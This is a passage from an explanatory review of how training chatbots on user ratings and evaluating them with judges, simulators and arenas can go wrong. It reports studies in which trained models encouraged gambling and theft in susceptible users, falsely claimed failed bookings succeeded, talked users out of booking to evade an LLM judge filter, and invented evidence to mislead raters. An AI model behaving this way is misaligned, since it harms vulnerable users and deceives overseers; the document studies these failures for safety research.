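where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted divergence from the original policy. Allowing *K* to grow well beyond log *M* brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model playing the human and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. If the formula holds, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%.

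Rare but enormous errors in the reward are especially dangerous. A training method that limits only the average drift from the original model can raise the reward a great deal, with almost no drift, by making one wildly overrated reply slightly more likely. *Whether or Where?* (2026) credits Kwa and colleagues with analysing this "catastrophic Goodhart" effect in 2024. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that choosing the highest-rated of *n* replies is less exposed to this effect, since it can pick only from replies the original model wrote.

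Gao and Aouad both define the true value by the large model's preferences. Their experiments therefore measure how far an optimised chatbot departs from the preferences behind the labels, but not how far those preferences depart from considered judgement. More ratings and better reward models narrow only the first gap. In the invented example, a model that predicted the thumbs ratings perfectly would score B higher with complete confidence, and training against it would produce more replies like B. Training can find and increase pleasantness, as Meta's hearts and the GPT-4o update showed.

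### Is it paternalistic to overrule a rating?

Users are well placed to judge their own conversations because they know why they asked, what they have already tried and how much detail they can use, while an annotator has only the transcript. Overruling them also has drawbacks. For example, correcting users' complaints about refusals taught WildReward to favour proper refusals but made it worse at preferring helpful answers when the question is harmless.

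The studies that find fault with users' preferences also rely on standards that a user could reject. Cheng and colleagues mainly use a Reddit forum's verdicts to judge who was wrong. They acknowledge that these verdicts may reflect the norms of one population, although judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. Kleinberg and colleagues treat what a person prefers when planning as their "actual" preferences, but someone who plans to work all evening and chats with a friend instead has not necessarily made a mistake.

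Sharma and colleagues count heavy delegation as potential disempowerment, but they do not regard deference as harmful in itself, and they concede that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They hold that people must discover their own values, so a chatbot that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that user, even if the aim is to help. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, where they put immediate safety first.

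Appealing to considered judgement answers part of the objection, because users still decide whether a reply served them. A developer can ask people a month later whether some advice helped without overruling them, but one who trains on predictions of their answers is again deciding on their behalf. Users can also misjudge advice in hindsight, since sound advice can turn out badly through bad luck.

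Discounting a rating is easiest to justify when the user lacked a fact and would change the rating if they learned it, as with the hidden installation error. It is hardest to justify when the user knew everything relevant and wanted something the developer disapproves of, such as an hour of comforting chat. Flattery about a quarrel is an intermediate case. The user knows their own side better than any annotator could but has not heard the other person's side, which Cheng and colleagues found the flattering replies were less likely to mention.

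## Does training on ratings teach a system to influence its users?

A system can raise its ratings by giving better replies or by changing the user who rates them. The voicemail system that persuaded callers to save their messages did the latter. Any policy that maximises the return over a conversation can gain this way if a reply changes what the user believes, wants or does, and later ratings depend on that change.

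Suppose sceptical users ask a chatbot about an expensive supplement. In this example, with invented numbers, a balanced reply gets an average rating of 0.6. An enthusiastic reply gets 0.5 because the users are still sceptical when they rate it, but it wins many of them over. Those users enjoy hearing more about the supplement, so they rate the next reply 0.9 on average.

| First reply | First rating | Second rating | Return |
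|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

With a discount factor *γ*, the enthusiastic reply has the higher total discounted reward when 0.5 + 0.9*γ* > 0.6 + 0.6*γ*, that is, when *γ* is above one third. Training on single replies amounts to setting *γ* to 0, so it favours the balanced reply and removes the incentive to create believers.

Training on single replies doesn't remove the incentive to please users who already believe. If an advertisement has convinced a user, an enthusiastic reply gets the higher rating immediately. A reply can also persuade users before they rate it. If the enthusiastic reply convinced users by its last sentence, its own rating might be 0.7, and training on single replies would favour it too.

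### When the reward function can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover this problem. In their dynamic reward MDP, the reward function *R_θ* depends on *θ*, the user's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change *θ* as well as the ordinary state:

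$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob rates the first theory −100, but it convinces him, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing him two theories breaks even and showing him three gains 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

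The original Bob would object to this policy even if his future self liked it, while the converted Bob would want the system to convert him again if he ever lost his beliefs. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to decide which Bob's judgement counts. They cannot decide this from the mathematics, because the same numbers could be used to model a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love reading.

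Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores objections the user had before the influence |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
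| Natural shifts reward | That of the user as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping users develop further, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, with no effect on how the user develops allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Leaves influence that pays off at once |
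| Privileged reward | That of one version of the user, chosen by the designer | The designer has to choose correctly |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every version of the user that could arise | Often permits only inaction |

Under the last objective, the system may influence the user only if every possible version of the user would find the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for some versions of the user without becoming worse for others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

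Initial reward can be unsafe even though changing the user doesn't change the standard. If a user of a therapy chatbot starts out endorsing an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot would keep encouraging it even when the user was about to question it.

Final reward is the closest of the eight objectives to considered judgement, but the converted Bob would still give the system an excellent review a month later. Waiting until users know the consequences of a reply is therefore not enough if the system has also changed how they judge those consequences. Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators rate a reply after it may already have persuaded them.

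### What a short horizon prevents

Training that looks only a few steps ahead cannot discover influence that takes many steps. It also leaves less time for influence to pay off, as Bob's case shows. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second point for simple models in which the system can permanently switch the user from one reward function to another. If the switch would raise the user's average long-run rating, making it always scores higher when the horizon is long enough.

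But training with a short horizon can also leave out the later harm of influencing users. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A system that considers only the next step chooses clickbait, but it can learn to avoid it if trained with a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, though no single horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

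Training on whole conversations can teach a chatbot to ask useful questions, but it can also restore the incentive to change the user. CollabLLM avoids part of this problem because its simulated user has a fixed goal, and each conversation is scored against that goal. If the reward were the user's own ratings, the chatbot could earn a higher reward by talking the user into an easier goal.

### What a model learned from simulated users

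Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a harmful reply can earn a better rating. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations, and another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

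In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits the feedback that deployed products collect. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

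| Setting | Situation | Replies | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft, and likes encouragement | 1 | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see that | 2 | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
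| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever. In the booking setting, the model sometimes carried on as if it had never tried to book. It also sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which could lead the user to give up on the trip and have no failed booking to complain about.

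The advice setting is closest to the supplement example. Simulated users who took the risky step had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model got higher ratings by changing what they did. In the therapy talk and politics settings, the model gave only one reply, so it could not benefit from later ratings. The harm in those settings shows that training on single replies can still teach a model to exploit weaknesses that users already have.

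Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person, such as Bob's conversion, which their experiments did not test.

### Singling out the susceptible

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy talk, because many real users would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of susceptible and non-susceptible users. The model received notes about each user, much like a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

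Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the susceptible group shrank.

Even a small share of susceptible users can be enough for ratings to reward influencing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that susceptible users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and caution 5, while other users rate encouragement 3 and caution 8. If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, encouraging everyone earns a higher average rating than cautioning everyone only when more than 56% of users are susceptible. If it can, encouraging just the susceptible users raises each of their ratings by 4 points, however few they are. With 2% susceptible, the average rating rises only from 7.94 to 8.02, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

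The model also learned to target susceptible users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned even faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the model could tell the users apart only from what followed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

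Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. A user reveals much more, in the conversation and through any memory the product keeps.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

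They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, which used a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and using versions together did not give the benefits of each.

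In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The judge missed much of this even though it could see the failed bookings and had been told that users could not.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter failed differently. It removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the borderline ones that remained. If mildly encouraging replies get higher ratings than neutral ones, training can push a model towards stronger encouragement than in any example that passed the filter. The same judge could therefore flag many of the finished model's harmful replies, even though using it as a filter had not prevented them.

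Standard tests missed much of the change. One public test of sycophancy checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. A toxicity test has the model complete sentences. None of these tests resembles a conversation with a dependent user who wants permission to gamble.

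Scores often barely changed even when every user in training had been susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm.

Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers prompted the therapy model to reason privately before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

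*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct test, which uses participants in the US, UK and India and covers public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how people's beliefs and behaviour change, and some of the decisions have real stakes. Such a test could still miss targeted behaviour if few participants resembled the people a model had learned to target.

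### How much can simulated users prove?

Williams and colleagues told the language model playing a susceptible user to reward bad advice, and the chatbot learned to give that advice. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such feedback, but they don't show how many real people would reward bad advice.

Williams and colleagues reply that their aim was to show that the behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. They accept that their booking tool fails unrealistically often and that, unlike in their advice setting, risky choices do not usually lead to better ratings. But they argue that the 2% result shows the behaviour can emerge even if most users are unlike the simulated ones, and that it is plausible that a few people do reward flattery or bad advice. They add that testing this on real users would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

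The reply is strongest for therapy talk, the only setting in which they tested what happens when just a small minority of users is susceptible. They suggest that a model could also learn to identify the people most likely to enjoy a risky choice, but did not test that.

Their simulated feedback was also much more frequent than real feedback, since one conversation in eight received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If 2% of users are susceptible and users leave hearts on 0.1% of replies, as they do at Meta, susceptible users would leave about 20 hearts per million replies. That is too few for a small product to learn much from, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could collect plenty.

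The main model was also small by current standards, but the researchers found similar increases in harm when they repeated the experiments with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They expect better training methods to make the problem worse. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly in conversations of up to ten steps compared with one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and may be right, but their experiments do not confirm that longer horizons make influence worse.

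### Did training mislead human raters?

To support the realism of their results, Williams and colleagues cited a study with human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten programming students ten minutes to judge each program.

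Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted also rose, by about 24 points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models invented supporting evidence or wrote incorrect programs that were hard to read but passed simple tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, in nearly 90% of cases the model lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the text.

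When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose above 70%. When they used the same model and prompts with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed low but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people.

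Wen and colleagues answered that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges often lack time to check a long source. This is true of some rating work, but a model that usually cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to sound right. The study is best read as showing what can happen when the model lacks the facts and the reward cannot be based on them. It provides little evidence about ordinary RLHF.

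This weakens the support that Williams and colleagues drew from it. Carroll worked on both their paper and the critique. The critique does not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Later experiments and field data

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) provide independent evidence, again mainly from simulations. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who chose between two messages, and training favoured the message that most of them chose. The two models had instructions to stay truthful.

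Harmful content, such as false product claims or disinformation, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, in many cases from a low rate. Disinformation in one model's social media posts had the largest relative increase, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same kind of training reduced the other model's rate from 7.8% to 5.5%.

Human participants preferred one trained model's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Training on simulated approval can therefore produce text that real people find more persuasive. But the test did not show that false claims caused the preference. In the sales task, one model made more false claims after training but won hardly any more simulated customers, so the added false claims were not simply what it took to win customers.

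Evidence from deployed products is less direct. OpenAI did not separate the effect of user ratings in the GPT-4o update from the effects of its other changes. Williams and colleagues observe that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companies that optimised for user feedback, including Chai. But companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, so this pattern does not show that optimising for feedback caused the harm.

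Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not attribute the rise to any particular model, because the mix of people leaving ratings, or their trust in AI, may have changed.

When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, that risk usually grew as the conversation went on. Users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built further claims on the answer. This resembles the cycle in Bob's example, but the data do not show that training on ratings produced it. Many of these users were looking for agreement, and the transcripts cannot show how far their beliefs would have shifted if Claude had not agreed.

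## How can one tell whether a conversation went well?

A measure of a conversation can capture whether the user's task got done, how the conversation felt, or whether the user was better off later. These can conflict. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot that helps pupils with maths homework. One writes out full solutions, and the other makes the pupil attempt each step first.

| Measure | Full solutions | Attempt first |
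|---|---|---|
| Homework answers correct | 95% | 85% |
| Pupils' average rating, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Average exam mark a month later | 58% | 66% |

Developers rarely know what happened to a user a month after a conversation, so they mostly measure whether the user completed the task and how the user felt about the conversation. A homework chatbot that teaches less than another version can still get higher homework scores and ratings that same evening. The two measures can also disagree. After training, NJFun completed more tasks, but its ratings did not improve.

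### PARADISE: letting satisfaction set the weights

Early developers of telephone systems had several measures and no agreed way to combine them. One train-timetable system checked details with the caller explicitly and succeeded more often, but its calls were about twice as long as those of a rival that confirmed details in passing. Was the accuracy worth the time? Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed to settle such questions by estimating how much each factor contributes to user satisfaction:

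$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here *κ* measures task success. It compares the details that the system and the caller exchanged, such as the departure city, with the correct ones, and adjusts for chance matches. If 79.5% of details match and chance alone would produce 7.9%, *κ* is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or about 0.78. Each *c_i* is a cost, such as the length of the call or the number of utterances spent resolving misunderstandings. The function 𝒩 converts each value to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average, which puts all the measures on one scale. Linear regression then finds the weights *α* and *w_i* that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

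Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data from 16 users, half of whom used system A and half system B.

| Average | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, *κ* | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The regression gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. System A is 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average on success and 0.69 above it on repairs, so its performance is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. System B scores higher, although it got more details wrong, because these imaginary users disliked repairs more than they valued accuracy.

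When satisfaction is the target, task success counts only as far as it affects users' survey answers. A caller who hears the wrong departure time and hangs up content will give a good rating, which won't reflect the train they miss the next morning. If many callers are satisfied with wrong information, the regression will give accuracy a small weight. The error can persist, because Walker and colleagues suggest that once developers have the weights, they can stop collecting ratings and predict satisfaction from the formula.

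The researchers acknowledge that *κ* treats a slow train and an express as equally good answers. They also warn against applying one system's weights to another without testing. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the predictions carried over better to some systems than to others, and that the framework could not distinguish between groups of users. By the time of the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers mostly used PARADISE as a baseline for newer methods, many of which still have satisfaction as their target.

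### Ratings from users and from onlookers

People can score single replies or whole conversations. Scores for single replies show where a conversation went wrong, which an overall rating does not. For this reason, the organisers of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building social chatbots, had annotators label 160,000 utterances for qualities such as whether a reply made sense and stayed on topic (*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018). But a reply can be good on its own and bad in context, such as "Have you seen any films lately?" when the chatbot asks it for the third time.

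The competition also asked users how likely they would be to talk to the chatbot again, on a scale from one to five. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 of these rated conversations, all about films and all with the chatbot that won in 2018. Users gave 44% of them the top score. An expert who read 50 of the top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a lower score.

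The researchers then had two experts compare about 400 pairs of conversations and pick the one in each pair after which they would be more likely to return if they were the user. The experts agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but less closely with the users.

| Gap between the two users' ratings | Pairs where experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
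| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point gap between two conversations' ratings barely helps predict which one an expert will prefer, since experts disagree with the ratings almost as often as they would with a coin toss (50% of the time). One reason is that different people gave the two ratings, and one person may give a four where another would give a five. Liang and colleagues conclude that the ratings are very noisy. The ratings can still show which of two chatbots people like better on average, but they are a poor way to find the individual conversations that went badly.

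The high agreement between the experts shows that they applied the same standard, but users may not share that standard, and the experts could still be wrong. The question was whether the user wanted to come back, and the user knows that better than someone reading a transcript.

Many users gave no rating. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that fewer than half of the conversations in the 2017 competition were rated, and *Athena 2.0* (2021) reports that about 20% of users gave ratings in a later year. The 2018 paper proposes using conversation length instead, partly because longer conversations contained more turns with praise. That is weak support, because a longer conversation also has more chances for praise.

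Some of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in what happened. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or documents with one of nine assistants. When two people used the same assistant on the same writing topic, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases. In 35% of cases where two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. A single conversation is therefore weak evidence about an assistant, even when the rating is accurate.

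### Comparing two conversations side by side

To avoid the problem of differing scales, *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) has a judge compare two complete conversations side by side, each between a chatbot and a person, and pick the better chatbot. The judge is supposed to ignore what the people said.

The wording of the question put to judges matters. Li and colleagues tested 13 versions on pairs in which a human speaker should clearly beat a weak chatbot, and measured how often the judges agreed.

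| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| If one is interesting and one is boring, who is more interesting? | 86.7% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |

Each question had only about 20 judges, so one person accounts for roughly five percentage points, and the difference between the first two rows means little. All the judges also saw the same hand-picked pair for each task. Agreement would probably be lower for two chatbots of similar quality.

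Side-by-side comparison was somewhat more sensitive than rating scales. On one task, it showed significant differences in eight of the ten pairings of four chatbots and a human, while ratings showed them in six. Li and colleagues also tried a cheaper version in which each chatbot talks to itself and people compare the results. This produced mostly the same ranking, but one model that beat a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons when talking to people won only 26% when talking to itself, because its conversations with itself quickly broke down.

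ACUTE-Eval can catch repetition and other faults that develop over several turns. But its judges only read the conversations, so it measures how they think a conversation would feel to take part in. The conversations were also small talk or chats about a topic, in which nobody needed anything done.

### Estimating satisfaction from behaviour

Since few users leave ratings, developers also try to predict the ratings users would have given. The self-feeding chatbot described earlier did this from the user's words. Search engines have long used clicks and reading time. A search is usually considered successful if the user opens a result and spends more than 30 seconds on it.

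That interpretation fails when the search page starts with an AI overview, a generated summary meant to answer the question directly. A user may open a web page because the overview left something out, or because it interested them enough to read more. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, propose a method called STaRS to tell these cases apart. A language model receives the query, the overview and a description of what the user did, including how long the overview was on screen, which results they opened and what they searched for next. It interprets each action in context, labels it as a good, bad or neutral sign, then predicts the user's rating from one to five.

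Wang and colleagues tested STaRS on 554 queries from a laboratory study and on logs from a commercial search engine, where a pop-up had asked for ratings. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Method | Laboratory | Search logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using only the query and overview | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Best conventional model using behaviour | 0.33 | 0.41 |
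| STaRS | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Behaviour clearly adds information that the text lacks. Still, a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the average error on the search logs was about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. That may be enough to monitor a whole product, but it is an unreliable way to judge any one answer.

The training data also came from people who chose to answer the pop-up, and they may differ from other users. The target is satisfaction, as in PARADISE. A user who reads a false overview, believes it and closes the page leaves the same record as one who got the right answer.

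### LLM judges, and whether satisfaction tracks success

Before releasing a new customer-service agent, companies often test it with simulated customers and have an LLM judge score the transcripts. Developers commonly validate such judges by checking that their scores agree with people's. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined how well this agreement validates a judge, using retail and airline tasks for which a program can check whether the agent did what the customer needed, such as changing the right order in a database.

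A panel of three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes. The LLM judges' satisfaction ratings correlated closely with the panel's, at about 0.83 to 0.85. But of the 40 conversations that the panel found satisfying, 23 had failed. The table compares that failure rate with the rate for the whole sample.

| Evaluator | Failed, among those approved | Failed, among all |
|---|---|---|
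| Human panel, rating satisfaction | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM rating how the conversation felt, without seeing the task | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM rating service and resolution, with the task and the agent's actions visible | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The panel's approval did not indicate whether the task had succeeded, although with only 40 approved conversations the margin of error is about 15 points. Using a judge that could see the task and the agent's actions halved the failure rate. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence a judge has rather than its capability. This fits the earlier finding that LLM judges often preferred replies that left the user's problem unsolved.

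The better-informed judge was also good at ranking agents overall. Its ranking of 25 configurations had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task success. However, when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, it picked the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for larger gaps. The 31% estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 12% to 50%), but gaps this small are common when a company compares two good candidates. Judges also favour agents from their own model family. A Claude judge gave Claude agents an advantage of about 0.75 points out of 7, relative to the scores from a GPT judge.

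Automatic checks can be wrong too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in an earlier version of the same benchmark. They judged that 71% of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded.

When satisfaction and a check disagree, either could be wrong. An agent may have told customers that a change had gone through when it hadn't. The participants were acting, so they had no real booking to lose and no reason to look into it afterwards. Or the program may have accepted only one final state of the database when another would have served the customer equally well. Later audits did find faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and checks. To find out which was wrong, someone has to read the conversation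 and the record of what the agent did.

### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares one of them, GPT-4o, with the human participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
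| Switching to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent couldn't waive a fee, people got annoyed and demanded to know why, while the simulated customers politely tried something else. The simulators also tended to give all the details at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines similarity in behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

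Better instructions did not easily fix this. When the researchers told one model about the differences they had found, it behaved more like people in some ways, but its overall score on a smaller set of tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found similar problems outside customer service. They took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations, on subjects from nutrition to job applications, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a detailed character. The simulated users also gave much more praise, perhaps partly because they all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to a mix of other, often older chatbots that may have deserved less praise.

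A simulator that is realistic in one setting may work poorly in another. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to the real conversations in that study. But in the customer-service study it scored 62.0, well below general-purpose models, because it was bad at following a detailed role.

A simulator can rank assistants correctly without being realistic in every respect. Dou and colleagues gave simulators a profile of each real user, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The correlation between simulator-based and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. But they extracted the profiles from conversations with real people, so the method still needs real users at the start.

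Absolute success rates are less dependable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulator. Simulated users made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that, in the same experiment, simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups better than others. An average can therefore hide poor service to the groups they imitate badly.

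An LLM judge is not a safe way to check a simulator's realism either. In *ToolTurns* (2026), one scored simulated users higher on quality than a reference set of dialogues (0.851 against 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing methods for evaluating user simulators give lower scores to faulty ones. They broke a simulator in ten ways, for example by making it approve faulty work, forget the user's requirements or treat one agent more leniently than the others. Of the four sets of measures, two detected six of the faults, one detected five, and the one adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. No set detected the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. Some combined scores rose when simulated users accepted faulty work.

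Their own set of measures caught all ten faults, but they designed it after seeing what the others had missed, so a fair test would need new faults. They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

### Public arenas

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, lets people judge models on their own questions. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it.

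The votes record which answer people liked, usually before they had a chance to act on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. This claim is too broad, because some visitors can check the answer, for instance by running its code. But votes don't always reflect ability, as happened with early versions of GPT-4o.

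Competition distorts the rankings further. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The best of many scores is partly luck, so this is another case of the winner's curse.

The top of the table can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports this for honest votes, and cites earlier work in which a few hundred fraudulent votes out of 1.7 million were enough to change the leading positions. The site has defences against such fraud, including limits on votes from one internet address.

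### What a short A/B test cannot show

Unlike the methods above, an A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference in their behaviour that is too large to be luck must come from the version. The users are also real and have real purposes. But the test covers only what the company records while it is running. The A/B tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew days after releasing it.

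A two-week test cannot distinguish a lasting improvement from the appeal of novelty. Users may enjoy a livelier tone at first but find it tiresome by the second month. The test also cannot detect effects that appear only after it ends, such as the lower exam marks in the homework example.

Rare harm is hard to detect even when it is immediate. In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Suppose a new version raised that figure by a quarter, to 0.095%. A company would need about 370,000 conversations with each version, and a reliable way of recognising the harmful ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance threshold. A test large enough to measure thumbs-up rates could easily miss the increase.

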